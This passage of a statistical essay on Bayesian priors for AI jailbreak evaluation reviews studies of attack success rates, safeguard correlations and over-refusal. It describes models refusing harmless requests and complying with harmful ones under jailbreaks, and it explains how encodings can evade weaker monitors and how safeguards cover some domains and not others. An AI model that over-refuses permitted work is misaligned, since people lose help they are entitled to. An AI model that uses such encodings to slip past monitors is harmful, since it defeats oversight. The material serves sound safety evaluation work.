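At a failure rate of 10%, with ω² = 0.5, a category's own result gets a weight of about 31% after ten attempts and about 82% after 100. The rest goes to the level estimated from the other categories. The formula fails when a category has no failures, because the observed log-odds are then infinite. Software avoids this by working from the counts.

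*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four methods on two question-answering benchmarks and one AI agent benchmark. The methods are simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, a bootstrap of whole clusters, and a hierarchical model in the HiBayES package. The first two ignore the structure of the data and gave biased estimates that could suggest differences between models where none existed. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the cluster bootstrap's.

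That stability is useful but does not prove that the estimates are accurate. Pooling makes estimates more stable even when it pulls them toward the wrong value, as it would for a model with one unusually weak category.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest inferring a difference between two estimates when their credible intervals do not overlap. This rule is too strict when the results are positively correlated. In the paired test of 50 requests, the 95% intervals for the two failure rates overlap from about 7% to 14%, yet the probability that role-play has the higher rate is 98%.

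### Choosing between a hierarchical model and a bivariate beta

In practice, the two approaches differ mainly in the inputs they need. An evaluator can set up the Olkin-Trikalinos prior from four judgements about one new model. A hierarchical model is most useful when results from many tested models can determine τ² and ω². With only one model tested in two categories, the correlation depends almost entirely on the priors for the two variances, and the evaluator has to elicit beliefs about log-odds instead of imaginary requests.

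The hierarchical model has a clear advantage with more categories. For 11 hazards, its simple version needs only 13 parameters (an average for each hazard and two variances), whereas an Olkin-Trikalinos prior would need 2,048 cells. However, this version gives every pair of hazards the same correlation, which cannot be negative. An evaluator who expects fraud and privacy failures to be more closely linked than fraud and hate would have to add further effects.

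The hierarchical model is also more flexible with paired requests. The evaluator can add an effect for each request, so that a request that more easily breaks one attack's target also more easily breaks the other's. This separates the correlation between outcomes from the correlation between rates, whereas the Olkin-Trikalinos prior forces the two to be equal on average.

When failures are rare, a beta prior is more suitable than a normal prior on the log-odds, at least with default settings. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. For pass/fail results, its default prior for the average log-odds is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. If an evaluator coded unsafe responses as 1, this prior would give only a 2.5% chance that the typical failure rate is below 5%, while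 Beta(1, 19) gives a 62% chance. The choice of prior would matter little in a large test, but with little data the default would make a safe model look worse than it is. Users can change the default, and the software samples more cautiously when an observed rate falls below 1%.

The beta prior is easier to compute for one model when the prior's parameters are fixed. The short sampler described earlier is enough, while Luettgau and colleagues rate a hierarchical model as moderately difficult to implement and demanding to check. But the beta prior may lose this advantage if the evaluator estimates its parameters from data. Pilditch chose a logit-normal hierarchy over a beta-binomial one because it was computationally more reliable.

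The beta prior is also simpler to explain, because experts can check its table of imaginary requests. Few people can judge whether the variance of a model effect should be 0.5 or 0.8, so an evaluator who uses a hierarchical model should show experts the failure rates it predicts. The beta prior is therefore usually the better choice for two categories and one new model, while the hierarchical model is usually better for a benchmark with many categories and models.

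### Bivariate beta priors in AI evaluation

A single arXiv search found no AI evaluations that use a bivariate beta prior, though it could have missed some. The closest papers it returned use simpler priors. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, each prompt has its own independent beta distribution, so results on one prompt do not affect the estimate for another. *Don't Pass@k* considers priors based on data from related models, but only in simulations where sets of biased coins stand in for the models. In some of those simulations, such a prior made the ranking of the models less accurate.

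Bowyer and colleagues' paired method resembles a bivariate beta prior in that it estimates two success rates and a correlation together, but it compares two models on the same questions, and the correlation applies only to the models' outcomes. The two success rates have independent uniform priors. The researchers chose these priors because they wanted the benchmark results alone to determine the error bars, and they warn that informative priors can be arbitrary.

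The same paper does contain an Olkin-Trikalinos distribution, although the researchers do not use it to link two failure rates. To analyse a classifier's mistakes, they put a Dirichlet prior with all four parameters equal to 1 on the shares of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Adding the shares of true positives and false negatives gives the share of items that are truly positive, and adding the shares of true positives and false positives gives the share that the classifier labels positive. Under this prior, these two sums each follow Beta(2, 2) and their correlation is zero.

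## When the correlation fails to carry over

The evaluator's ρ of 0.5 comes from past models, or from experts who remember them, but it has to hold for a new model, attack or safeguard. Recent studies show several ways it can fail to do so. In some cases the past figure was sound but conditions changed, and in others it never measured the correlation between two failure rates.

### Requests that are easy for every attack

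Many published correlations are outcome correlations. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows why a high outcome correlation may reveal little about the two attacks or safeguards being compared. The researchers tested seven safeguards one at a time on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a filter that blocks improbable text, two classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and a guard model, a separate language model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Against each safeguard, they ran an automated search for a working jailbreak three times for each of 100 harmful requests.

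Leaving out the guard model, the phi coefficients for the 15 pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The researchers also ran the search three times with no safeguard, and those runs agreed with one another about as closely, with phi coefficients from 0.564 to 0.658 and an average of 0.620. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, none by more than 0.026. The correlations between safeguards therefore suggest shared blind spots only when they are compared with zero rather than with the runs that had no safeguard.

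Runs without a safeguard agree because some requests are easy to get through and others are hard. Zero would be the right baseline only if all requests were equally difficult. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds on a given request, and m the average of p over all requests. If two runs of the same attack are independent for any given request, then

expected phi = (variance of p across requests)/[m(1 − m)]

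This is the intraclass correlation described earlier for repeated attempts. If role-play's success rate varies across requests as Beta(0.5, 4.5), the results of two rounds of role-play on the same requests will have a phi of about 0.17. A phi of 0.17 between role-play and encoded text would then be no evidence that the two attacks exploit the same weakness. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request broke the undefended model, the average phi for their 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

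Pairs that included the guard model had much lower phi values, from 0.014 to 0.110. The guard let through only 3% of attacks while the text filter let through 72%, and phi can't be high when two rates differ this much. The upper limit given earlier for ρ in the Olkin-Trikalinos prior also applies to phi, and for these two rates it is 0.11. The guard and the text filter had a phi of 0.110, the value expected if every request that got past the guard also got past the filter. Someone who took 0.11 as near-independence would expect the filter to block about 28% of those requests.

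Safeguards that block nothing distort phi in the other direction. When the researchers ran the same 800 prompts through every safeguard, two safeguards blocked none of the prompts, so both returned the model's own responses and the phi between them was 1.

An evaluator can check for shared difficulty by running one attack twice on the same requests. If the results of two role-play runs agree no better than those of role-play and encoded text, the paired results reflect the difficulty of the requests and don't justify a high ρ. The evaluator should then choose a smaller value or estimate it from several models. This same-attack baseline needs several runs, since the three values on a second target, Llama 2, were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171.

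A pattern found with one attack may also not hold for another. In a second experiment, a language model rewrote its own prompts after reading the target's replies, using about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first search. The success rate against the other six safeguards fell from 65–75% to 7–24%, as expected from a much smaller search, but the rate against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%. An evaluator who expected the rates to move together would have predicted a rate below 3% for the guard model. A new attack method therefore needs direct tests, even if it has the same aim as an old one.

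### A new training run

Earlier results seem most relevant when the new model closely resembles the old one. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how far that holds. They took one-billion-parameter models from 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe that differed only in random seed. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

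For each pair of models, the researchers correlated their non-refusal rates across prompts. A rate estimated from twenty responses is noisy, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, they estimated each model's reliability from how well two halves of its responses agreed, then divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

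| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | How often a lead of 10–20 points between two attack templates reverses |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 2.2% |
| The same data, but not the same run | 0.811 | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 26.6% |

Of 91 attack templates, the same one was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run. But this was true of just 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

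These correlations compare two models across prompts, so none can serve as ρ, but they are relevant to how much weight the evaluator should give a predecessor's results. Results for particular attacks will probably carry over well if the new version is the old model with further safety training, but they may not if the developer has pretrained it again, even on the same data.

The study also suggests a limit on the prior sample size. A single model's average non-refusal rate typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the mean for its data recipe, so two models from the same recipe would typically differ by about 3.44 × √2, or 4.9 points. The average rate, as scored by the judge, was 52.8%, and a standard deviation of 4.9 points around that rate corresponds to a prior sample size of about 100 by the beta variance formula. The first model's overall rate would therefore count as only about 100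 attempts on the second, however many attempts testers made on the first. This limit is probably too high for real successors, which usually change in data, size and safety training as well, although nobody has repeated the experiment with large models.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the study mentioned earlier that red-teamed Opus 4.8 and the two Fable models, gives an example from deployed systems. It compared an automated tree search, which refines prompts step by step, with a single persuasive rewording of each request.

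| Model | Tree search | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% |

Both rates fell and then rose, which fits a positive correlation. But from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of tree search rose by a factor of less than two, while that of persuasion rose by a factor of 18. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. If the order of the attacks changes or the gap between their success rates closes, an evaluator should give the old counts less weight and test both categories again.

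### Two models compared across five categories

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) reports correlations that look closer to what a prior needs. Pal tested 12 models with up to 671 billion parameters on 400 harmful requests, 80 in each of five harm categories, placed inside published jailbreak templates. For each pair of models, Pal correlated their failure rates across the five categories. The correlation was 0.97 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and −0.13 for Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

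Pal calls these figures exploratory, because with only five categories a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.99. More categories would make the figures more precise, but the figures would still measure whether two models are weakest in the same categories. The evaluator's ρ instead describes whether models with a higher failure rate in one category also have a higher rate in another. If Pal had tested only role-play and encoded text, each model would have only two rates, so the correlation between any two models would be exactly 1 or −1 unless a model's two rates were equal.

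The paper also allows the right comparison, because it lists six models' failure rates on cybercrime requests and on requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN). The two rates have a correlation of about 0.95 across the six models, but this falls to about 0.82 without Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model that failed on 88.3% of cybercrime requests and 54.4% of CBRN requests. Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B had similar CBRN rates (27.3% and 25.2%) but different cybercrime rates (30.4% and 53.2%).

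*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a larger comparison of this kind, across 13 open models and five benchmarks. Within a benchmark, the average rank correlation between one harm category and the others ranged from 0.66 for financial advice to 0.84 for adult content. Three of the 13 models had had their refusal behaviour removed. Such models tend to be unsafe in every category, which raises the correlations. A shared judge can also raise them.

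A wide mix of models is a poor guide to ρ for a frontier model, which the evaluator should compare with a narrower group. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 in a mixed pool, and the comparable models vary only half as much in category A. If the straight-line relationship and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation within the narrower group is

(0.8 × 0.5)/√[1 − 0.8² + (0.8 × 0.5)²] = 0.55

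The evaluator can check for this problem by recalculating the correlation without the weakest models. If it drops sharply, the lower value is the better starting point for ρ. Categories that test very different behaviour may need an even lower value. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks of AI agents.

### Safeguards that cover one domain

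Developers can also protect one category and leave another almost unchanged. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, may be designed for a single category of malicious requests. In a talk, Davies (2025, *State of Jailbreaks*), a researcher at the institute, described a model that took experts about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harms. A gap this large makes it unsafe to infer one category's protection from the other's, even though hours of effort are not failure rates.

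Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and gave Fable 5 extra safeguards in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. In Franco's tests, the success rate of attacks on cybersecurity topics was about 33 times as high against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5. For child safety, it was only about twice as high (10.78% compared with 5.15%). Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are different models, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference, but safeguards that covered cybersecurity and not child safety would produce this pattern.

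Two requests that an evaluator files under "cybersecurity" may get different protection, because such safeguards may cover only some cybersecurity-related uses and their coverage can change between versions. Anthropic's description of its Fable classifiers lists four categories and gives examples of cybersecurity-related uses that the classifiers do not cover. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 allows some vulnerability discovery, as Opus 5 does.

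AISI warns that an attacker may be able to use an encoding that the main model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not. Suppose a developer adds such a monitor, and it stops almost all role-play attacks. If a role-play test then finds no failures, the old prior would lower the estimated failure rate for encoded text, even though the monitor does nothing to stop encoded attacks.

The warning signs are a release note that names a protected domain, one rate dropping to nearly zero while the other stays the same, or a sudden rise in blocked responses. Fable 5 answered 56% of the tree-search attempts in Franco's study, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. After a change like this, the evaluator needs a new prior, and changing only the mean for role-play may not be enough. With means of 1% for role-play and 5% for encoded text, the Olkin-Trikalinos prior allows a correlation of at most 0.44,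 which rules out the old value of 0.5.

Another option is to treat the model and the safeguard separately:

failure rate = (share of attempts on which the model complies) × (share of those that the safeguard misses)

The evaluator can link the two categories through the first factor and give the second factor its own prior in each category. This requires tests with the safeguard turned off. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, reports category results for the model without its system-level safeguards. Such scores can inform the first factor but not the failure rate of the deployed product.

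The evaluator should still test the complete system, because safeguards interact. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards together, they succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with the 47% predicted from their separate tests.

Safety training can also affect categories unevenly. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how much computation attacks need, found that safety training made a small Qwen model easier to exploit than its base model in privacy, fraud and malware, given the same amount of computation. A prior that allows only positive correlation cannot represent a trade-off in which one failure rate falls as the other rises.

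### Unsafe compliance and over-refusal

The clearest negative relationship is between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Both are failures, but a model that refuses more of everything will answer fewer harmful requests and over-refuse more often.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured correlations between safety benchmarks across 134 models, using log-odds scores that account for question difficulty. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Higher scores are better on all three, so converting both scores in a pair to failure rates reverses the direction of each and the correlation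 stays negative. The same trade-off did not appear for AdvBench and Health-ORSC, so it depends partly on which benchmarks are used.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's two target models differ in the same way. Without safeguards, Vicuna failed on 74% of attacked requests and refused 8% of harmless ones, while Llama 2 failed on 15% and refused 50%. Adding the guard model to Vicuna cut its failure rate to 3% but raised its refusal rate on harmless requests to 26%. A developer can also adjust this trade-off after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and kept working on a more precise one, which meant balancing false alarms against missed harmful requests.

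The Olkin-Liu prior cannot express this negative relationship between two failure rates, because its correlation is always positive. If testers found no unsafe responses, the prior would lower the estimated over-refusal rate when it should raise it. The evaluator could instead apply the prior to the unsafe-response rate and the share of harmless requests that the model answers, which would make the correlation between the two failure rates negative. But the means would again nearly determine the correlation. With means of 10% for unsafe responses and 20% for over-refusal, it would be about −0.28.

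The Olkin-Trikalinos prior does no better, because its correlation can't go below −0.17 at the same means. Its four cells also make little sense here, since no request is both harmful and harmless. A Gaussian copula with a negative parameter is a better choice if the evaluator wants beta marginals. A bivariate logit-normal prior most closely matches the published figures, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues worked on a log-odds scale. Testing over-refusal directly is also relatively easy, since it needs no jailbreaks.

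### Allowing for the possibility that the link has broken

Often the evaluator doesn't know whether a past correlation still holds. A mixture prior, used earlier to compare results with and without borrowing, can represent this uncertainty:

prior = w × (joint prior with ρ = 0.5) + (1 − w) × (two separate priors)

Here w is the probability that the link still holds. Both parts have the same marginals, so the overall correlation is 0.5 × w, or 0.25 when w is one half. The new results then change w according to how well each part predicted them:

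new w = w × J/[w × J + (1 − w) × S]

where J and S are the probabilities of the results under the joint prior and the separate priors. As before, role-play results alone leave w unchanged. The table extends the earlier example, which started with w at 50%, to other results from ten encoded-text attempts. J and S are the probabilities of the encoded-text result, given the role-play result.

| Role-play failures | Encoded-text failures | J | S | New w |
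|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 | 0 in 10 | 50% | 66% | 44% |
| 20 in 100 | 2 in 10 | 13.5% | 7.8% | 63% |
| 0 in 100 | 0 in 10 | 84% | 66% | 56% |
| 0 in 100 | 2 in 10 | 2.4% | 7.8% | 24% |

Most results on one model barely change w, but evidence can build up. If three comparable models in a row gave the second result, w would rise from 50% to about 84%.

For a single model, the mixture is only slightly better than a smaller ρ. In the last row, the mixture gives an encoded-text estimate of 9.4%, while a single Olkin-Trikalinos prior with ρ = 0.25 gives 9.0%. A smaller ρ is enough when the evaluator thinks the link has weakened. The mixture is more useful when the link may have disappeared altogether, for example when a developer has added a safeguard without saying what it covers. If the evaluator already knows that the safeguard covers only one category, a fresh prior is better than either.

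### Why some borrowing is still reasonable

None of these failures shows that the right correlation is zero. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found positive average correlations for all ten harm categories they examined. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of malicious request, in every system it tested, so a single weakness can raise several failure rates at once. An improvement can also lower several rates at once. Besides strengthening GPT-6 Astra's protection against harmful cyber actions, OpenAI added general robustness training, and it reports that the model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

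With separate priors, role-play results would not affect the encoded-text estimate. If many role-play failures lead the evaluator to test encoded text sooner and the link turns out to be false, the evaluator runs some unnecessary tests. A false link does more harm after a clean role-play result, because the evaluator might skip tests that would have found a real weakness. This difference supports the earlier policy of letting role-play results raise the encoded-text estimate but not lower it.
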